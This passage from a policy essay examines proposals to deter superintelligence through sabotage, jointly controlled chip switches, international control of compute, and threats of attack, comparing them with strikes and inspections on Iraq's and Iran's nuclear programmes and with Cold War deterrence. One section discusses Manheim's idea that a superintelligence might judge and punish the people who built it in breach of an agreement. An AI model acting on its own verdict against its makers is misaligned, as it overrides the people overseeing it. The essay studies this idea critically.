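Governments could also agree in advance on a way to stop AI chips without blowing anything up, such as the jointly controlled off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention. If the switch required both governments' consent, the one breaking the rules could refuse. If either could use it alone, China could shut down American AI services over a false alarm, or at the start of a war over Taiwan.

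Scher and colleagues describe two possible additions to their treaty besides the switches that American and Chinese officials might install in each other's datacentres. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so those in a country that left the treaty would eventually stop working. Governments could also move important AI facilities to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty.

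With expiring licences, a government that withheld approval by mistake could later let the chips start again, which would be impossible if a switch had destroyed them. It could therefore act on weaker evidence. But either government could halt both countries' AI industries by refusing every renewal. Any of these devices would also have to resist tampering by the country that owned the building. Otherwise, governments would still need the threat of sabotage to back up the switch.

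Under any of these arrangements, only members would have agreed to the means of stopping them, unless chip makers put the locks into every chip they exported. A non-member could then accept the lock by buying the chips, although it might have no other supplier.

A multi-sovereign proposal from 2026 would spread the power to stop AI projects more widely. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few heavily monitored sites, far from cities, and supervise all AI research above a certain scale. It could punish violations by restricting access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power, with harsher penalties needing more votes. If the organisation failed to act, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any country with suitable weapons could attack a site.

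The low voting threshold is meant to stop a group of powerful countries from protecting a dangerous project, while keeping any one country from abusing the switch. That balance seems hard to get right. If the organisation had 60 members with equal votes, 18 could use the switch, so the 27 countries of the European Union could turn off American datacentres without anyone else's support. The threshold could be higher, even above half, but that would make it easier for a powerful bloc to protect itself. Whatever the threshold, a country with missiles could disable datacentres without a vote.

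The proposal would replace the race with supervised development. The organisation would keep building AI that it considered safe and could pause if it could not make the next system safe. A large enough minority of member states could also impose a pause against its wishes. The arrangement could produce a halt, but the organisation would still have the means to resume development at any moment. Its sites would also be extremely valuable to anyone who took control of the organisation.

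Members would accept all this by joining, but the proposal relies on pressure to get them to join. Britain, France and other European countries would announce in advance that they might intervene if someone automated AI research outside a cooperative arrangement. They would leave the threshold for intervention vague and escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks and, if necessary, missile strikes. The author calls this a warning rather than a threat, since its purpose is everyone's safety, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

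Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, which is one argument that strikes on datacentres need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia had already invaded Ukraine, whereas a French missile aimed at an American datacentre would start a war between allies.

### Punishment by the superintelligence itself

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, David Manheim (2026) proposes a threat that no army would have to carry out. Governments, companies and the public would declare that breaking an agreement on AI is unacceptable and that violators should lose more than they gained. The declaration would become so well known that any future superintelligence would learn of it, probably from its training data. If the system shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who broke the agreement to build it, or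 might punish them.

Manheim's idea makes winning less attractive, so sabotage, which makes winning less likely, doesn't have to work as often to deter a state. In the earlier model of the builder's choice, a state gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 50 if a rival sabotages it, so sabotage must work more than 67% of the time to deter the state when the rival is holding back. If the state now sees a 40% chance that its superintelligence will bring a loss of 100 instead of a gain of 100, success is worth only 20 on average, and sabotage has to work only about 29% of the time.

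The effect is weaker if the state thinks its rival is racing. If the state would lose 50 by holding back, no rate of successful sabotage would deter it from racing, whether success is worth 100 or 20. Manheim's proposal could still help if the state believed that the rival's superintelligence might turn on its makers too. If that belief cut the state's expected loss from 50 to 30, sabotage would have to work 71% of the time to deter it.

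All this depends on a cheating developer building an AI that cares about the agreement. The developer might instead try to train an AI that obeys its makers regardless of the agreement. Manheim replies that this would be self-defeating, since its makers couldn't trust an AI with no respect for promises either. The warning is reasonable, but a developer confident in its training methods could ignore it. Developers that already doubt they can control a superintelligence have the most reason to heed it, and they also have other reasons to stop.

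The superintelligence would decide who had cheated only when it was too late to prevent its creation. It might also excuse a government that broke the agreement in response to a rival's breach. Manheim does not require every country to sign, and a builder outside the agreement might still worry about how its AI would judge it. But a country that never promised to stop has not betrayed anyone, so it is unclear why a fair-minded AI should treat it as a traitor. Manheim says his proposal would not be enough to ensure safety. He offers it as a way to strengthen other agreements, whose rules people would still have to negotiate.

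### Whether threats lead to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states will not hurry to open their datacentres to inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. On their account, a standoff would give states the means to enforce an agreement before they signed it, and inspections could later supplement espionage and sabotage.

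*Against racing to AGI* partly supports this view, since mutual sabotage would slow both sides, reducing the incentive to race. But it also warns that deterrence risks military escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open what might turn a standoff into a verified agreement to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja give a reason why both sides would want such an agreement, but do not show that frightened governments would manage to negotiate one.

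A threat of attack gives a government a reason to negotiate if it knows what to stop and believes that complying will end the attacks. The draft treaty would help by requiring attackers to announce their conditions for stopping. A threat with a vague red line is less useful, because a government that has made concessions may still fear attack and decide to hide its projects instead.

It would also matter whether the state making the threat accepted the same limits. The Time essay by supporters of deterrence recommends expanding American cyberattack capabilities and says offence is probably the best defence. Chinese officials who read that might harden their datacentres before considering inspections.

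Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in a different order. Governments would begin with steps that build confidence, such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials and research on ways to verify what chips are doing. They would also avoid building secret datacentres. Tighter limits would follow as political support grew, and the right to attack violators would come with the final agreement. This seems less likely to cause a crisis than starting with sabotage, but it depends on governments being worried enough to cooperate before anyone forces them to.

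Even after signing, the two countries would find it hard to separate inspection from preparation for war. The draft treaty counts cyber capabilities among the means of verification that members promise not to obstruct, provided their use respects international law. A hacker who can see what a datacentre is doing may also be able to damage it. Both governments would receive the full register of declared chip clusters, which would make it easier to punish cheating but would also give each side a list of the other's most important AI targets in a war over Taiwan.

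## Attacks and inspections in Iraq and Iran

Other states have tried to restrain the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran through both attacks and inspections, and these efforts are the closest precedents for restraining AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" rather than to nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. They wrote this in September 2025, three months after the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and five months before it attacked Iran again.

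A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Most countries have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect their nuclear material to verify this.

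### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Israel's response resembled the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed for AI. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israel began by filing a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers. In April 1979 its agents blew up parts of the reactor at a factory in France, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. The project continued, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started running.

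Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least a decade, and that many Western officials eventually agreed. Reiter, a political scientist, doubts that the reactor could have produced a bomb soon. The CIA estimated that it could make one kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis two, the French four and the Israelis eight. Even the most advanced bomb design needs five kilograms, so Iraq would have taken between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody had noticed.

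Somebody would probably have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium from the reactor. French technicians worked there every day, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than its research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

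After the strike, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, because Iraq was at war with Iran and had been considering nuclear weapons since 1971.

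Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the strike and started one because of it. But losing the reactor also forced Iraq to enrich uranium, a slower and more difficult method. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her view of the earlier programme as "basically drifting", without consistent political support for a weapon.

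Some analysts dispute that the programme was so harmless. FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (2011) cites reports that Iraq was within a few years of a simple nuclear device at the start of the 1980s. Reiter thinks it is an exaggeration to say the weapons programme began with the strike, because in December 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb. However, the evidence for that order comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom other insiders have accused of lying about his work.

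The strike had a clearer effect on secrecy. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter their facilities, mask their heat, and build walls that would blow outwards in an explosion, leaving the structure standing. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

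When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and argue that it might have had one if Osirak had survived. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several bomb design problems, which would have delayed them whichever material they used. Researchers have memoirs and Iraqi records, but still disagree about whether the strike delayed the bomb or brought it closer.

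### Disarming Iraq after 1991

The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait bombed the nuclear sites it knew about. Inspectors who arrived after the war were surprised by how extensive the secret programme was, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. The IAEA had been visiting Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year, but it inspected only what Iraq declared, and much of the secret work took place in other buildings at the same site.

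The UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors demolished the main centre for designing a bomb, destroyed the equipment for enriching uranium, and by early 1994 had removed all the weapons-usable uranium from the country. Iraq resisted. In September 1991 its soldiers surrounded a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents about the weapons programme. Iraq revealed much more in 1995, but only after Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan.

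Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. But after the United States invaded in 2003, its investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

This is the best evidence from either country that outsiders can stop a weapons programme for more than a decade. But Iraq had lost a war and was under severe sanctions, so its consent meant very little. Nobody could impose similar terms on the United States or China without first defeating a nuclear power.

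The way the halt ended is also discouraging, because the American government said that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme even though inspectors had returned in late 2002 and reported no evidence of this. Inspections that find nothing are useful only if the government considering an attack believes them. Iraq's earlier deceptions made the inspectors' findings harder to believe, and an AI developer caught hiding one project might likewise struggle to prove that it had no others.

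### Stuxnet and the 2015 agreement with Iran

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has admitted doing so. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

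Some American officials estimated that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its total output of enriched uranium kept growing. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, after it had spread to computers elsewhere, and Iran could then protect its equipment. By late 2013, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the attack.

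Of the attacks on Iraq and Iran, Stuxnet is the most similar to sabotaging an AI training run. It gave Iran no clear warning, since the engineers at Natanz could blame faulty parts for the damage. Inspectors kept visiting the plant throughout, perhaps because Iran did not at first know about the attack.

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain. In exchange for relief from sanctions, it reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and used only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It sent almost all of its stock abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete so that it could not produce plutonium there.

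Inspectors monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. They could also ask to visit suspicious sites that Iran had not declared, and a procedure would settle any dispute about access within 24 days. The agreement thus addressed the weakness Iraq had exploited before 1991.

American officials measured the agreement's success by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. The officials estimated that the agreement increased breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The agreement limited uranium enrichment but did not halt it. Critics objected that some of the restrictions would expire after ten or fifteen years.

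In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year and then began to exceed them one by one.

Sabotage continued and seems to have made things worse. An explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and in November assassins reportedly used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required enrichment to 20%, which began in January 2021. Iran restricted inspections in February. In April another explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60%. By 2024 American officials thought Iran's breakout time had fallen to one or two weeks.

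### The bombing of Iran and the loss of inspections

The danger of uranium enriched to 60% is greater than the number suggests, because most of the work comes at the beginning. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Turning F kilograms of uranium into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste takes

P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

units, where p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the original material, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

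Making a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work, under typical assumptions about waste. Starting from 60% enriched uranium takes only about 2.2 units, if the waste still contains 20% uranium-235. Iran had therefore already done about 99% of the work.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material on 13 June 2025. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* explains that, by the agency's own standard, this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

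Suppose Iran has a hidden plant with 200 centrifuges, each performing five units of work a year. With a tenth of the stockpile, the plant could make enough 90% uranium for a bomb in about three weeks. Starting from natural uranium, it would need almost five years. An attack that destroyed nearly all of Iran's centrifuges would therefore achieve much less if the stockpile survived.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reported an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that the campaign had knocked out almost 22,000 centrifuges. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later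 estimated one to two years. A Carnegie Endowment analysis published in June suggested that Iran had moved its most sensitive material before the attack. According to the analysis, the pause would probably be temporary unless Iran's leaders chose restraint and diplomats restored inspections.

Neither has clearly happened. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed on a plan for new inspections. But European governments had already begun to restore UN sanctions over Iran's breaches of the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions took effect later that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran formally ended the inspection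 plan in November.

Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) explains that the loss of inspectors also made diplomacy harder, because each government had to rely on its own intelligence and negotiators had no agreed facts to start from. The same could happen after an attack on an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will lead to inspections, but in Iran, carrying out a threat ended many existing inspections.

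In February 2026 American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva, and the head of the IAEA attended to advise on verification. The second meeting was on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes damaged the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and a factory that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. Without access to the sites, the IAEA could assess the damage only from satellite images and Iranian reports.

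Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil normally passes. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), a ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the two countries signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they failed to do so.

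The memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran had agreed to let the IAEA visit, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's Foreign Ministry Says No Visit Scheduled for UN Inspectors* (2026) reported that Iran denied any visit to the bombed sites had been arranged.

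By late November inspectors had not seen those sites for almost a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium. In early December Iran's foreign minister said talks were still possible if the United States was serious, while an Iranian naval commander said the strait was still closed and threatened to sink American ships.

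The bombing may also have kept inspectors from seeing an important new plant. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian officials could reasonably fear that showing the plant to inspectors would help someone bomb it. American and Chinese officials might have the same fear about a register of AI datacentres.

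### Delay gained and knowledge lost

The attacks and agreements in the two countries had very different effects on what outsiders could see.

| Measure | Effect on the programme | What outsiders could see | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on Osirak, 1981 | Disputed; may have sped up work on a bomb | Less, as Iraq moved to secret sites | Iraq's defeat in 1991 |
| Inspections in Iraq from 1991 | Stopped it | Much more, despite obstruction | Inspectors left in 1998; invasion in 2003 |
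| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Delay of months to two years | Little change | Discovery of the program; Iran added centrifuges |
| Agreement with Iran, 2015 | Breakout time rose from 2–3 months to a year | Much more | US withdrawal in 2018; Iranian breaches from 2019 |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Delay of months to two years | Almost nothing at the bombed sites | New attacks after eight months |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Still almost nothing at the bombed sites | No final agreement by December |

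The entries in the second column are not all comparable. Breakout time measures how much warning other countries would get if Iran rushed to make bomb material, whereas a delay measures how long Iran needs to repair damage. A country that needs two years to rebuild its factories could still finish a bomb much sooner in a small hidden plant.

A supporter of sabotage could point out that neither Iraq nor Iran is known to have built a bomb. Repeated strikes could also achieve more than a single one. In the earlier model of repeated attacks, a project never finishes if each attack delays it by at least the time until the next attack. If the 2025 strikes set Iran back by a year or more, the new strikes eight months later came soon enough to meet that condition.

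But the model assumes that the attackers know what they have destroyed. With the stockpile missing, they cannot tell whether Iran needs two more years or a few weeks. This uncertainty may force them to keep attacking, and each attack gives Iran another reason to keep inspectors out. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes offer a lasting solution, and argues that a government under attack also needs some incentive to give up the weapon.

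The agreements worked better than the attacks while they lasted. They revealed more and required no new fighting, although sanctions put Iran under heavy pressure to sign and a war had forced Iraq to accept inspections. Both failed largely because of decisions in Washington. The 2015 agreement detailed how to deal with Iranian cheating, but it could not stop an American president from leaving. A treaty on AI would depend even more on the United States, since most of the leading companies are American.

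### When states may attack to prevent a threat

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. It has two main exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Some lawyers think a state may use force in self-defence only once an attack on it has begun. Many others would also let it strike first if an attack is imminent and it has no other way to stop it. They call this pre-emptive or anticipatory self-defence. Most governments and lawyers consider preventive force, which is used against a danger that may appear months or years later, illegal. If it were legal, any state could attack a rival that was growing stronger.

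Israel justified the Osirak strike as self-defence. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that it had prevented another Holocaust and that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). The Security Council rejected this justification and unanimously adopted Resolution 487, in which it strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter, called it a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

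The United States voted for the resolution because, its ambassador explained, Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether the United States would object to a strike made as a last resort. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, and Israel never paid compensation.

Governments reacted less uniformly to later strikes. Few condemned Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, partly because Syria denied building one and Israel did not acknowledge the attack for more than ten years. In 2025 Israel presented its strikes on Iran as a last chance to remove a threat to its existence, and the United States told the Security Council it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

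Russia and China condemned the 2025 strikes. The G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, but French President Emmanuel Macron said the American bombing had no legal basis. The head of the IAEA cited resolutions in which its member states had declared that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and the UN Charter.

The claim of an imminent threat was particularly hard to defend. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that Iran was technically close to a weapon, but American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that it was not building one. The day before the strikes, the IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors. That finding strengthened the case for putting pressure on Iran but did not authorise any country to bomb it.

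In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that 23 members voted in favour, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstaining. The vote concerned Iran's obligations, not whether the attacks were legal, but it shows that a country can lose support by shutting inspectors out even when it has been the victim of a disputed attack.

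Under these rules, a missile strike on a datacentre to prevent superintelligence would be very hard to justify. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a danger that might appear after months of automated research would not usually count as imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be an act of war, but most states would have to accept a much wider idea of self-defence for this to hold. Publicly threatening such a strike would also be a problem, since the Charter prohibits threats of unlawful force.

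A group of legal experts assembled by NATO's cyber defence centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to respond in self-defence. Corrupting a training run without breaking any chips would be harder to classify. It might still violate the other state's sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about when cyber operations do so.

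A treaty like MIRI's could help by having its members consent to strikes in advance. That consent would not bind countries that never joined, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise a strike on an outsider, but China and the United States can each veto its decisions. Each would probably veto a resolution that approved an attack on its own datacentres or condemned an attack it had carried out.

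These strikes suggest that the law affects who supports an attacker more than whether it attacks. That support could matter for AI, because an attacker might need other countries to stop selling chips to the developer it had bombed. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq never got a replacement reactor from France, but it obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany, so losing one supplier was not enough to stop it.

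### Would attacks on AI projects work differently?

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked them, and both were much weaker than the United States. Even so, the 2026 war severely disrupted shipping. According to the Iranian naval commander quoted by Xinhua, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a drop of about 95%. China or the United States could retaliate against an attack on its AI companies with far more than a blockade. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

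The attackers also wanted to stop others from acquiring something they already had. Israel is widely believed to possess nuclear weapons, and Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could have them when Iraq could not. In a standoff over AI, both sides would be pursuing superintelligence and both could attack. That might make a bargain fairer, but each side would also fear what the other might do first.

The threat of attack may have helped deter Iran from building a bomb. Iran was very close to having one for several years but, as far as American intelligence could tell, did not try to build it. Other possible reasons include sanctions and divisions among its leaders. If fear of attack did hold Iran back, it prevented only the last step, because Iran continued to enrich uranium to nearly weapons grade. An AI developer might similarly automate nearly all of its research and stop just short of what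 its rivals had threatened to punish.

Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon could be measured. Before the bombing, the IAEA could state the size of the enriched uranium stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram, and a standard formula could turn stocks and centrifuges into an estimate of breakout time. There is no comparable formula for AI. A figure for the share of research led by AI, such as the one Anthropic publishes, cannot be converted into the number of weeks left before superintelligence. Governments disagreed about Iran's intentions despite these measurements, and they would have less evidence for judging an AI company.

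AI projects are easier to find in other respects. A plant with 200 centrifuges could fit in an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel, but a frontier datacentre is hard to hide or bury. Most datacentres would also be much easier to destroy than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran built that plant deep inside a mountain, and the United States needed its largest conventional bombs to damage it.

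Destroying chips could also cause more lasting damage than destroying centrifuges. A few hundred surviving centrifuges could finish enriching Iran's uranium, which is already close to weapons grade, but an AI developer would probably need many thousands of chips to continue training frontier models. If it could not buy replacements, it might be delayed by years.

On the other hand, the results of AI research are easier to save than uranium. Iran had to move its stockpile physically, and any material it lost would take years to replace. A developer can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives and keep the copies in several countries. They would preserve all the training completed so far, much as uranium enriched to 60% preserves most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Researchers would also remember their best methods, just as Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge when they lost the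 reactor.

A country's response to an attack may depend on how far its nuclear programme has advanced. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that has mastered most of the technology can recover faster, and has more scientists and officials with an interest in carrying on. An attack might lead such a country to build the weapon it had only prepared for. In 2011 she cited Iran as a country where this could happen.

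The leading AI developers in the United States and China resemble the advanced case. They have experienced researchers, working models and powerful political supporters, so an attack would be unlikely to make either country give up. It might instead end an ongoing debate inside the government. Rendall and colleagues found that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. An American attack on a Chinese laboratory could give China the same reason to start racing that the attack on Osirak gave Iraq to start its own program in earnest.

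## What nuclear deterrence did and did not stop

Two AI powers would be more evenly matched than Iraq or Iran was with its attackers. The best-known standoff between equals is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each country could destroy the other even after a surprise nuclear attack, so neither gains by striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that threats of sabotage may postpone superintelligence "much as mutual assured destruction once restrained the nuclear arms race".

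The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and never fired them at each other. Deterrence may explain that restraint, but it is much harder to argue that deterrence stopped them from building more.

### Building under deterrence

The warhead numbers below come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The last column adds the main agreements of the time.

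| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | None |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | Partial ban on nuclear tests (1963) |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | Freeze on missile launchers and limits on missile defence (1972) |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | Limits on missile defence; caps on launchers (1979), never ratified |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | Ban on medium-range missiles (1987); START I cuts in long-range weapons (1991) |
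| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | New START limits on long-range weapons (2010) |

The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from about 2,600 warheads in 1955 to about 62,000 in 1985. By then, each country had long been able to destroy the other. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads, 97% of them American, Soviet or Russian.

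The American stockpile gives some support to the claim that mutual deterrence encouraged restraint. According to Pentagon figures quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, it peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 22,217 by late 1989, before any treaty in force required cuts in long-range weapons. Extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy. But the Soviet stockpile grew more than sixfold between 1965 and 1985 under the same mutual deterrence.

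Deterrence can even be a reason to build. Suppose a country wants N warheads to reach their targets after a surprise attack. If a share s of its arsenal would survive the attack, and the enemy could shoot down a share m of the survivors, the country needs

N / (s × (1 − m))

warheads. In the 1960s the Pentagon thought that about 400 one-megaton warheads would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If a fifth of the arsenal would survive and the enemy had no missile defence, the United States would need 2,000 warheads to deliver 400. If the enemy then built enough missiles to leave only a tenth surviving, it would need 4,000. The enemy could do the same calculation and see the extra American missiles as a reason to build more of its own.

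The agreements before 1987 did little to stop this. The 1972 freeze limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries put several on each. START I was the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range weapons, and it let each side inspect the other's bases. But Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements generally did not require anyone to destroy warheads, and they did not cover short-range weapons or those in storage. The two stockpiles shrank by about 85% between 1985 and 2015, probably in large part because the Cold War ended. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

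Deterrence may not fully explain the restraint in using nuclear weapons either. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* mentions another theory, that American and Soviet leaders had serious moral reservations about starting a nuclear war.

A standoff like the Cold War would let both countries build superintelligence and then deter each other from using it. Deterrence by sabotage is supposed to stop them from building it. The nuclear equivalent would have been an American threat to stop the Soviet Union from building its first bomb, while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who usually opposed war, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, which made MAD possible.

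### An agreement to stay vulnerable

Missile defence threatened to worsen the arms race. In the example above, if the enemy could shoot down half of the surviving warheads, the number needed would double. Missile defence could also tempt a country to attack first. According to AI Frontiers, its first strike would not have to destroy every enemy missile if its defences could stop the few that remained.

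The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's ballistic missiles. Each country could protect two small areas, with up to 100 interceptors per area. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one area. They verified compliance mainly by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its defences from them.

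Hendrycks and colleagues take the ABM Treaty as a model for AI. They worry that even a rumour of a heavily protected datacentre could make rivals fear a bid for dominance, and recommend formal understandings that nobody will build one. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for two and a half years before signing the treaty, which fits poorly with their claim that mutual sabotage can bring stability without lengthy treaty negotiations.

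The treaty was also easier to verify than a ban on hardening would be. A missile defence system needs large radars and launch sites that have few other uses. A satellite could spot a datacentre under construction inside a mountain, but it could not see better passwords, stricter background checks or a spare copy of a model.

The two arrangements also leave different things exposed. Under MAD, cities stay vulnerable, but governments protect their weapons in concrete silos and submarines to ensure they can retaliate. Better protection makes a surprise attack less attractive to both sides. Under deterrence by sabotage, the AI project itself has to stay vulnerable, so a government that protects it could provoke an attack.

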